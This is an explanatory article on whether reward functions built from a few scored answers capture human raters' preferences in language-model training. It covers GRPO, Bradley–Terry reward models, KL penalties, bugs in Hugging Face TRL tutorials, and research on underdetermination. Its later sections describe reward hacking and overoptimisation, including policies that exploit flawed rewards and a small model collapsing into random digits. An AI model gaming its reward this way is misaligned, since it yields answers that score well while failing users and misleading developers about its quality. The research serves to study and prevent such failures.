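# Can a reward function that scores a few example answers capture what human raters want from a language model?

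## What do tutorials mean by a reward function?

In language model training, a reward function is a rule that gives each answer a number, and training adjusts the model to raise that number. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries things, receives a score for each, and gradually does more of what scored well. Developers use it late in building a chatbot, once the model can already produce fluent text, to bring its output closer to what people want, such as useful replies, faithful summaries and correct solutions. What people want is hard to write down, and training can only raise a number that can be computed, so the results depend heavily on how well that number reflects the judgement of the people who rate the answers.

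Programming tutorials tend to show a reward function a few lines long, then the scores it returns for two or three sample answers. That is fine for teaching code, but whether such a function, or one learned from a handful of scored answers, could represent raters' preferences depends on what training does with the scores.

### From a score to a changed model

A language model takes a prompt, such as "The sky is", and produces an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Reinforcement-learning researchers call whatever is being trained the "policy", which here is the language model. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make some answers more probable and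 others less. The only feedback at this stage is the reward function's score, with no example answer to imitate.

The examples below come from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a page of software documentation about one particular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they used it to train a model on mathematics problems. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ answers, and the reward function gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then works out an "advantage" for each answer:

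$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer that scored above the average of its group has a positive advantage, and the update makes each of its tokens more probable in that context. A negative advantage makes them less probable. Suppose the reward function simply counts characters, including the opening space and the full stop, and the policy has produced four answers to "The sky is":

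| Answer | Score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| " blue." | 6 | −0.82 |
| " grey." | 6 | −0.82 |
| " blue today." | 12 | 0 |
| " blue on most fine days." | 24 | +1.63 |

The mean is 12 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is 7.35. Some software divides by three, which gives 8.49 and slightly smaller advantages. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. After the update, the policy is a little more likely to go on to mention fine days and a little less likely to stop at "blue".

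Only an answer's score relative to the others in its group matters. If the function returned twice the number of characters, or the number of characters plus a thousand, the advantages would be the same, so a score of 6 means nothing by itself. If all four answers had the same score, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt, so the scores in a group need to vary. Hugging Face's *Implementing GRPO in TRL*, a course page for beginners, recommends 4 to 16 answers per prompt, and Shao and colleagues used 64.

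GRPO needs less computation than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the related algorithm used in earlier work on human ratings. PPO needs a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

### From raters' choices to a score

For open-ended tasks, where no program can check whether an answer is right, the standard method is to learn the reward function from people. Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to general instructions and produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

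Their procedure starts from a model that has learned to imitate answers written by people. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and raters say which they prefer. The researchers then train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model is usually another language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Finally, they train the original model, now called the policy, with that number as its reward. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward-model dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

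To get from choices to scores the researchers need an assumption about how the two are connected. Nearly always it is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It treats the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The reward model starts out with poor scores, and training improves them by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the prediction was bad. For a comparison in which the rater preferred answer $w$ to answer $l$, the loss is

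$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses A and 1.31 if the rater chooses B. A choice of B also changes the parameters more, in the direction that reduces the difference. When three raters out of four choose A, the average loss is lowest at a difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, where the predicted chance is exactly 75%. The difference between two scores thus encodes the odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other.

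Only the differences between scores for the same prompt affect the predicted preferences. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would fit the rater in the example just as well. And since raters compare answers to the same prompt, their choices don't show whether a good answer to one prompt should score higher than a good answer to another. Shao and colleagues note that GRPO fits well with such a reward function because it also compares answers only within a prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes any constant added to all the scores for that prompt.

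One more part of the procedure guards against the reward model's limits. Stiennon and colleagues were frank that theirs was an imperfect picture of the raters' preferences, with limited capacity and a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries. They therefore subtracted a cost from the reward whenever the policy drifted from the model it started as:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

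Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the starting model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.30, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the answer's reward. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is why the term is called a "KL penalty". Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for using it. It keeps the policy producing varied answers rather than a single kind, and it keeps those answers similar to the ones the reward model was trained on.

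The original version of GRPO has the same penalty, but in the training loss instead of the reward. Hugging Face's software sets $\beta$ to zero by default, which switches the penalty off, so a beginner who copies the tutorial code unchanged trains without it. Hugging Face justifies this default by citing several recent studies that found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO.

### The functions in the tutorials

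Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and datasets, and its library TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) is free software for the kind of training described above. In version 0.22.1 of the documentation, the section on writing one's own reward function begins with length. One version of the function counts characters:

```python
def reward_func(completions, **kwargs):
    return [float(len(completion)) for completion in completions]
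```

The library calls an answer a "completion". The documentation then tests the function on two completions, " blue." for the prompt "The sky is" and " in the sky." for the prompt "The sun is". The function returns 6.0 and 12.0. A second version, which counts tokens, returns 2.0 and 4.0.

The quick-start example at the top of the same page rewards variety instead. It trains a small model, Qwen2 with half a billion parameters, on a public set of prompts. Its reward function, `reward_num_unique_letters`, returns the number of different characters in each answer. Despite the name, it includes spaces and punctuation, and it counts capital and lowercase letters separately. It would return 6 and 10 for the two answers above. Hugging Face's beginners' course has a similar slip in a function that scores answers by how close they come to a length of 20. The text gives this length in tokens, but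 the code counts characters. Neither slip matters in a demonstration, but in both cases a single line of code measures something other than what is described, and the printed scores still look sensible.

These examples are meant to teach a programming interface, not to offer a theory of human preference. Hugging Face labels the unique-letters function a "dummy" in the code. The function must accept the prompts and answers as named arguments and return a list of numbers, one per answer. Length works well for teaching this because any reader can check the result by counting. An earlier quick start in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also used length, rewarding answers close to 20 characters, and Swift's *Reward Function*, a page for a different library, has a class with "Dummy" in its name that gives 1.0 to any answer over 1,024 characters.

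Hugging Face's version 0.22.1 page also goes beyond toy examples, with functions that check an answer's format or compare it with a known solution. By TRL version 1.6, the quick start in *GRPO Trainer* had replaced the unique-letters reward with a function that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct, which is much more plausibly what the user wants. The length examples remained further down the page to show how the interface works.

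The trainer's interface does not show where a score came from. The same argument accepts a hand-written function, a trained reward model, or a list containing both, in which case the trainer adds up their scores. It then updates the policy with the same formula whether a score summarises tens of thousands of human choices or counts characters.

The sample test's scores of 12.0 and 6.0 also don't show which answer GRPO would favor, because " blue." and " in the sky." answer different prompts and GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. In training, it would compare " blue." with other answers to "The sky is", and the test includes none.

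### Three cases, and three meanings of "capture"

A few scored answers can be used in quite different ways to make a reward function, and evidence about one use does not apply to the others.

When programmers write a reward function by hand, as with the length counter, they choose the rule first and then check it by looking at the scores of a few sample answers. Those answers don't change the function, and the check depends on the programmer's judgment. The function reflects what raters want only to the extent that the programmer wrote it into the rule.

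A reward model fitted to a few labels is different because the labels set its parameters, through the Bradley–Terry loss or a similar one. Ouyang and colleagues used the same method with tens of thousands of comparisons rather than a handful. Most such models start from a pretrained language model, but they learn to score answers from the raters' choices.

The remaining case is a judge model, a language model that receives instructions and one or more answers and returns a verdict. Lambert reproduces the instructions from one influential version, under which the judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and should not let the length of an answer affect its verdict. A developer can add a few labelled examples to those instructions, but doing so doesn't change the model's parameters. The model reads the examples as extra text, and most of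 its judgement has to come from what it had already learned.

In the weakest sense, a reward function "captures" raters' preferences if it ranks the answers they were shown in the same order they would. In a stronger sense, it must agree with them on new answers to prompts that weren't used to build it. Researchers test this by setting aside some of the raters' comparisons and counting how often the function predicts them. In both senses, the preferences are those of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

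The most demanding sense concerns the answers that the policy produces after training on the function. Training selects for whatever scores well, so these answers are not a random sample of new ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the difficulty as a shift in the answers being scored. The reward model learns from pairs of answers by the starting model. As training goes on, the policy's answers look less like those, and the reward model grows inaccurate on the answers it now has to score. Ackermann and colleagues also show that if the reward model cannot represent the raters' judgement exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers may not lead to the best policy.

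Which sense matters depends on how the function will be used. Sorting existing answers only requires it to agree with raters on new ones, while training a policy requires agreement on answers that don't exist yet. The length function's printed test doesn't meet even the weakest sense, because no rater has stated a preference between the two answers. If a rater had scored them 6 and 12, the function would pass, but so would any other rule that returned those two numbers.

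## How many reward functions fit the same few scores?

Any few scores fit an unlimited number of reward functions. Hugging Face's printed test gave " blue." a score of 6 and " in the sky." a score of 12. A developer who saw those scores without the code would probably guess that the function counts characters. But a function that triples the number of tokens would give the same scores, because the first answer has two tokens and the second has four. If the developer knows only which answer scored higher, even more functions fit, including one that counts the letter "s".

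### Three functions that agree on two answers

Three of the rules in Hugging Face's tutorial rank the two answers in the same order: the character count, closeness to 20 characters (minus the distance from 20) and the number of different characters. The table adds a longer answer to "The sun is", with " very" repeated eleven times, then " hot."

| Answer | Characters | Closeness to 20 | Different characters |
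| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| " blue." | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| " in the sky." | 12 | −8 | 10 |
| " very very … very hot." | 60 | −40 | 9 |

The new answer ranks first under the first rule and last under the second. It ranks in the middle under the third because it keeps reusing the same few letters. Policies trained separately on each rule would write quite different things.

More short answers would not have separated the first two rules. For any answer of length $L$ up to 20 characters, the closeness score is

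$$-|20 - L| = L - 20$$

which is the character count minus a constant. GRPO subtracts the group's average anyway, so on short answers it would make identical updates under both rules. A developer could check a thousand answers of 20 characters or fewer and still not know which of the two was running.

The answers in the original pair belong to different prompts, so a rater could not have helped there, but the second and third rows of the table share a prompt. If a rater preferred " in the sky." to the string of "very"s, that comparison would count against the character count but would not rule out the other two rules.

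### What a few examples do catch

Some mistakes show up at once. An early quick start for TRL, which the project's front page on GitHub also carried (Hugging Face's *TRL*), had this function under a comment promising to reward answers close to 20 characters:

```python
def reward_len(completions, **kwargs):
    return [abs(20 - len(completion)) for completion in completions]
```

The quick start's reward function lacks a minus sign, so an answer of exactly 20 characters gets the lowest possible score, 0, and an answer of 1,000 characters gets 980. Above 20 characters, the score is the length minus 20. Most summaries of Reddit posts, which the quick start uses for training, are longer than that, so the function rewards length.

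A user on Hugging Face's forum noticed this while reading the code and asked what they were missing in *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*. Another user replied that they had the same question and had raised an issue. Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* quotes a version with the minus sign.

The two sample answers would have exposed the bug. They score 14 and 8, so " blue." ranks first even though " in the sky." is closer to 20 characters. But the developer has to write down the expected order before looking at the scores to notice this, because 14 and 8 look as plausible as 6 and 12.

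Two examples are enough to catch this bug because it reverses every comparison in which one answer is closer to 20 than the other. They would also catch a function that crashes or returns the same number for every answer, but a function that is right most of the time is much harder to catch.

### How many tests would it take?

Let a test be a pair of answers to one prompt, together with a rater's choice. The function passes if it gives the higher score to the answer that the rater chose. If it disagrees with raters on a fraction $d$ of all such pairs, and the developer draws $n$ pairs at random, the chance that it passes every test is

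$$(1 - d)^n$$

| Disagreement with raters | Chance of passing five tests | Tests needed to bring the chance below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

Five tests will usually catch a function that does no better than a coin toss. But a function that gets one pair in five wrong still has a one-in-three chance of passing them all, and one that gets one pair in twenty wrong will usually pass. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed to reliably catch a function is about three divided by the fraction of pairs it gets wrong.

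All this assumes that the test pairs are drawn randomly and independently from the pairs the function will have to score. Tutorial writers instead choose examples that are short and easy to check by eye. Pairs from the same prompt also aren't independent, so a developer learns less from ten of them than from ten pairs with different prompts. Training widens the mismatch by moving the policy's answers away from those in the test.

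The calculation also holds only if the developer wrote the function before seeing the tests. If they instead try ten functions, each of which disagrees with raters on 20% of pairs, and keep one that passes, the chance that at least one passes all five tests is $1 - 0.672^{10}$, or about 98%, assuming the functions' errors are independent. In practice the errors would overlap, which lowers the figure. Still, a developer who keeps adjusting a function until it gets five examples right has learned very little from them.

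Training a reward model on a few labels searches a huge number of possible parameter settings for one that reproduces those labels. Reproducing them is therefore no evidence that the model captures what raters want, and only comparisons held back from training can test that. For the same reason, a judge model with a few labelled examples in its instructions needs to be tested on comparisons that aren't among those examples.

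### What unlimited comparisons would leave open

More comparisons shrink the set of functions that fit, but never to a single one, because a constant added to every score changes none of the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward function $r(x, y)$ fits the data, then so does

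$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ is any number that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the answer $y$. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so $C(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

In the tutorial's example, if $C$ is 10 for "The sky is" and 0 for "The sun is", the scores become 16 for " blue." and 12 for " in the sky." This reverses their order but changes none of the predictions about raters.

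Researchers deal with this ambiguity by picking a convention. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, notes that the best-fitting function becomes unique once the score of one reference answer is known. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models by, for example, taking the median of their scores. This is meaningless if each model adds its own constants to the scores, so they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Comparisons leave more undetermined when the model of raters is more flexible. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a spread as well as an average score, and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the two. It therefore adds labels on single answers, which record whether each one clears two fixed thresholds.

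Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does no harm in GRPO, but missing comparisons are a more serious problem. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B and answer C to D, all for the same prompt, and nobody compares across the two pairs. Six orderings of the four answers fit, including A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B. If a rater then prefers B to C, only A, B, C, D still fits, whereas if the rater prefers C to B, the other five do.

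Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study this problem in general in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that if raters' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, fitting one recovers the right probabilities for pairs of the kind that appear in the data, but the guarantee does not cover other pairs. How much data the method needs depends on how well the comparisons link the answers together and how lopsided the raters' choices are.

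Gaps can also concern a quality instead of particular answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, illustrates this with a reward that is a weighted sum of features, where comparisons reveal only the weights that affect differences between scores. If the two answers in every pair had the same length, the comparisons couldn't show how much weight length deserves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a more worrying case. If every rejected answer is obviously bad, a reward model may learn about format or refusals but nothing about subtle differences in truthfulness.

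### Does the ambiguity matter?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a precise way to decide. Write $R^*$ for the true reward function, $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as a trained policy. The data are good enough for the purpose if

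$$f(R) = f(R^*) \implies g(R) = g(R^*)$$

for every $R$. In words, any function that fits the data must give the same result as the true one. Take $f$ to be the order of the two tutorial answers. Character count and closeness to 20 agree on that, but a policy trained on the first would write longer and longer answers while one trained on the second would settle near 20 characters, so the data fail the test. For sorting answers of 20 characters or fewer they would pass it, at least as far as these two functions go.

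Skalse and colleagues show that raters who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about the scores than raters who never do. If a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, we can calculate the gap between the scores of A and B from the share of trials in which the rater chooses A. If the rater chooses A every time, we learn only that A's score is higher. Skalse and colleagues stress that calculating the gap requires unlimited repetitions of each comparison and mistakes that follow the model exactly.

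With only a handful of labels, nobody has repeated comparisons of the same two answers. If a rater chose A over B once, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 when A scores 1 point higher than B and 0.007 when A scores 5 points higher. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The gap in the finished reward model therefore depends on when training stops, or on any penalty the developer added to keep scores small.

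Training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose three answers score 1, 2 and 3. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, so it neither encourages nor discourages the middle answer. If the scores are 1, 2 and 100, the order is the same but the advantages are −0.72, −0.70 and +1.41, so GRPO discourages the middle answer almost as much as the worst one.

Skalse and colleagues study sequential decision problems in which every step can earn a reward, a broader setting than scoring one finished answer. Most of their results assume infinite data, and they leave the question of how much information a small dataset contains to future work. Their results therefore set a limit on how precisely data can identify a reward function in the best case, and a few labels leave far more reward functions possible.

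### Behaviour without assumptions about the rater

The argument so far assumes that raters tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which is whatever turns the person's wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the actions. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour in question.

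"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" finds that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. Among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour are that the person wants nothing and merely acts that way, that they want exactly what they do at every moment, and that they want the opposite and fail every time. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the person has the reverse wants and reliably acts against them.

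The mirror image is easy to see in the Bradley–Terry model. Replace every score $r$ with $-r$, and suppose that raters tend to choose the answer with the lower score. The predicted chance of choosing A over B is then

$$\sigma\big((-r_b) - (-r_a)\big) = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

exactly as before. This is TRL's missing minus sign again, except that now no number of comparisons could expose it. The developer could catch the bug in the tutorial because they knew which way round the scores should go.

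Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complicated than the degenerate ones. They support this with informal arguments, and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. The mirror image doesn't depend on that conjecture. For rating answers, the practical threat is smaller than the theorem might suggest, because raters have been asked to pick the better answer and it would be perverse to assume that they all pick the worse. Systematic errors are harder to deal with. If raters keep choosing an answer with a false claim in it, we cannot tell from their choices alone whether they like the claim or failed to notice that it was false.

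### The reply from ordinary machine learning

Every kind of learning from examples has this problem. Countless rules fit any set of labelled photographs of cats and dogs, including one that labels those photographs correctly and every other photograph a dog. Image classifiers still work well on new photographs because the learning method favours some rules over others even before training, and the favoured rules suit the task. Underdetermination alone therefore doesn't prevent a reward function from working.

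Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept this. People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They say their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few such assumptions will be sufficient, given enough data.

The reply is right, but with only a few examples, the choice of reward function depends almost entirely on the assumptions, so they need to be good. A general preference for simple functions isn't enough. The character count has the shortest code of the three functions in the table, but that is no reason to think that raters like long answers. The developer needs a bias towards functions that agree with raters on the answers the function will have to score.

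In a hand-written function, that bias comes from the programmer. A reward model or a judge model gets most of it from pretraining, and different pretraining can fill the gaps differently. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built from different language models, Gemma and Llama. When they score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scores variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model prefers variations of "Freedom".

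Researchers have not settled how accurate the assumptions must be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), which concerns learning from demonstrations instead of comparisons, proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of the human can produce a large error in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. A developer would have to find out whether a particular set of raters meets conditions like these.

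Even reward models trained on far more than a handful of labels can be about equally accurate on held-out comparisons and still favor different answers. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy, again varying only the seed. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may be between answers of nearly equal quality. Still, reward models from other pretraining runs gave a model's top-scoring answers significantly lower scores than that model did.

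Disagreement like this is useful to a developer who looks for it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a paper on underdetermination in machine learning generally, recommends training several models that fit the same data in different ways, since training only one hides the problem. With a few scored answers, a developer can do the same by hand. The developer writes down other rules that would give the same order, finds two answers to one prompt that the rules rank differently, and asks a rater about those.

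## What happens when a model is trained on an imperfect reward function?

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including answers that score highly by mistake. Training on a reward function can therefore produce a policy whose answers raters dislike, even if the function agrees with them on almost everything the starting model writes. This can happen with hand-written functions, fitted reward models and judge models.

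### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers contains a list of invented references. The reward function ranks ordinary answers as raters would, with scores close to 0, but it gives answers with invented references a 10 where raters would give −5. Its average error is only about 0.0015 points per answer. If a developer checks it on 500 comparisons, which contain 1,000 answers, there is a 90% chance that none of them has invented references and the check finds no errors.

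Suppose the developer trains with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt. An answer with invented references appears in about one group in 1,250. When one does, its advantage is about 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight, and the update makes similar answers more probable. Such answers then appear more often, and each appearance raises their probability again.

A KL penalty holds this back, and it also makes the end point easy to calculate. The policy with the highest penalised reward is

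$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

so an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score.

| Strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | Answers with invented references |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% |

A developer can learn very little about the trained policy from a reward function's low average error on the starting model's answers. The average weights each scoring error by how often the starting model gives that answer, and training changes how often the model gives it.

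Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a policy's outputs as its training went on. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lowest between reward models from different pretraining runs.

### What counts as reward hacking?

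Researchers call this kind of failure "reward hacking". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping forms. In one, the scoring rule is flawed, and the model earns reward in a way the rule's designers didn't intend. In the other, the rule may be reasonable, but the model finds a bug or loophole in its training environment. With single written answers, the scoring rule is usually the problem.

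The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average score of a policy's answers under the developer's reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ the average under the true one, here the raters'. The two functions are "hackable" if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

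Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the measured reward and makes the answers worse.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that the owner values equally. If the reward function counts only the attic and the bedroom, raising the measured reward never makes the owner worse off. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two clean. Leaving things out is harmless only when, together, they matter no more than any single thing the function includes.

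Hacking is unusually easy to avoid in that example because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A language model chooses its answers at random, and Skalse and colleagues prove a much more restrictive result for such policies. A pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or they rank every possible policy identically. Even a function that puts the answers in the right order can fail. In the earlier example, three answers have scores of 1, 2 and 100. Suppose raters value them at 1, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 2 on both scales. A policy that gives the best answer 10% of the time and the worst 90% of the time averages 10.9 under the reward function but only 1.2 for the raters.

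By this standard nearly every reward function is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is arguably too strict. Hackable functions don't always get hacked; in the example with three answers, training to the end would settle on the best one. Skalse and colleagues also note that, with some care, reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice. They advise limiting how far training goes, or which policies it can reach, and checking the finished policy separately before using it.

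*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to how developers work. It requires the reward function to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, since that is why anyone would choose the function. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the function ends up worse, by the true reward, than the starting policy. In one of the paper's simulations, the function rewards the average speed of traffic, which normally goes with shorter journeys. The trained policy has self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves faster while the cars stuck on the ramps wait indefinitely.

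This definition excludes reward functions that were wrong from the start. For example, TRL's old quick start had a bug, a missing minus sign, that made the function return the exact opposite of the intended score.

The spread of a reward function's scores affects how well training goes, as does their agreement with raters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes a reward function that ranked every answer correctly but gave them all similar scores. It trained a worse policy than less accurate functions whose scores were more spread out. The experiment used the RLOO algorithm. Another algorithm, GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would cancel the effect if all the gaps between scores shrank in proportion, but not if some shrank more than others.

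### Was the 20-character run a case of reward hacking?

Mukherjee trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts in about 20 characters. He used the corrected version of TRL's quick-start function, which subtracts one point for each character above or below 20, and added a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). Less than 1% of the way through the dataset, the model was answering every prompt with random numbers up to its 256-token limit. All eight answers in a group then had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped, with only the KL penalty still acting on the policy.

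Mukherjee presents this as a great example of reward hacking, but a hacked reward function should give high scores to bad answers. These answers were useless as summaries and also scored badly. If each token was a single digit, an answer had 256 characters and scored −236. An empty answer would have scored −20, and any 20 characters would have scored 0, the maximum.

"Training collapse" describes this result better than "hacking", since the policy never came close to a high score and stopped because its answers had become too alike to compare. His label still has some merit, because the measured reward may have risen while the summaries got worse, which would fit the definition of hacking. The reward function counts characters, while the limit is in tokens. A typical English token is about four characters long, so 256 tokens of ordinary prose would score around −1,000. A policy that always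 ran to the limit would therefore score much higher by switching to digits. Even a normal summary of 400 characters scores −380, which is worse than the digits.

The function worked as its comment described and would have passed the two-answer test. The failure depended on the model, the token limit and the training settings, none of which appear in a table of sample scores. Mukherjee suggests a larger model, a better prompt, a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty, or a judge model that penalises incoherent text. Hugging Face's software logs the share of samples in groups where every answer got the same reward, which would have shown the collapse immediately.

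### How far can training go before answers get worse?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides the clearest evidence from real raters. OpenAI's researchers trained a series of policies on an early version of their reward model, using different KL penalties, and raters compared each policy's summaries with ones written by people. Raters liked the summaries more after light training. With heavier training, their approval fell behind what the reward model predicted and then dropped, an effect called overoptimisation. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with their preferences, so they were less likely to choose a summary with a higher score.

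The same researchers tested ROUGE, a hand-written measure that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained only to imitate people, and about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. The researchers also drew several summaries for each post and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model.

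Measuring such curves in detail with human ratings is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

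They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$, which leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far either method had moved from the starting policy by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

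where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The first part of each formula is the initial gain and the second is the loss that eventually overtakes it.

For best-of-$n$ the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the formula gives:

| Answers drawn, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
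| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 is no better than picking it from six, and by 24 million the entire gain disappears. The proxy score would keep rising down the table.

The researchers settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results well up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores fell more slowly. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't overoptimise more.

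Why does the gold score fall, instead of just levelling off? Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Choosing answers with a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of the apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

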